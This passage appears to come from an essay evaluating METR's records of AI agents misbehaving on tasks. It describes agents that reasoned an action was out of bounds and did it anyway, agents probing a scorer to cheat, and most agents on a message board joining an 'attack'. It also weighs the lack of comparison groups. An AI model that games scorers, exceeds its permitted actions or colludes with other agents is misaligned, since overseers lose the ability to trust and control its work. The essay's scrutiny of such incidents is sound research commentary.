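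The agents' written reasoning is another advantage over the ape studies, which had no record of what Washoe was thinking when she saw the swan. METR could read an agent's reasoning as it noticed that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway. Such reasoning can be inaccurate, as Claude's account of how it added numbers was, but it is more convincing when it fits what the agent did next. For example, agents that already had the flag spent days investigating the scorer, which supported what they had written about it.

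The objection about missing comparisons is harder to answer. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, so the 1,200 that used the message board were probably no more than about 6 per cent of the total. Many of those had found it because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The figure of more than 90 per cent for agents that joined the attack therefore describes an unusual group, and a typical agent might not have done the same. METR's records cover only agents that used the board, so we can't compare them with agents that had similar tasks and didn't use it.

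METR would like companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that the underlying "motives" would be among the central questions in these investigations. METR has already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Such records would be far more useful if they also showed how many agents given the same task and opportunity did their work without incident.
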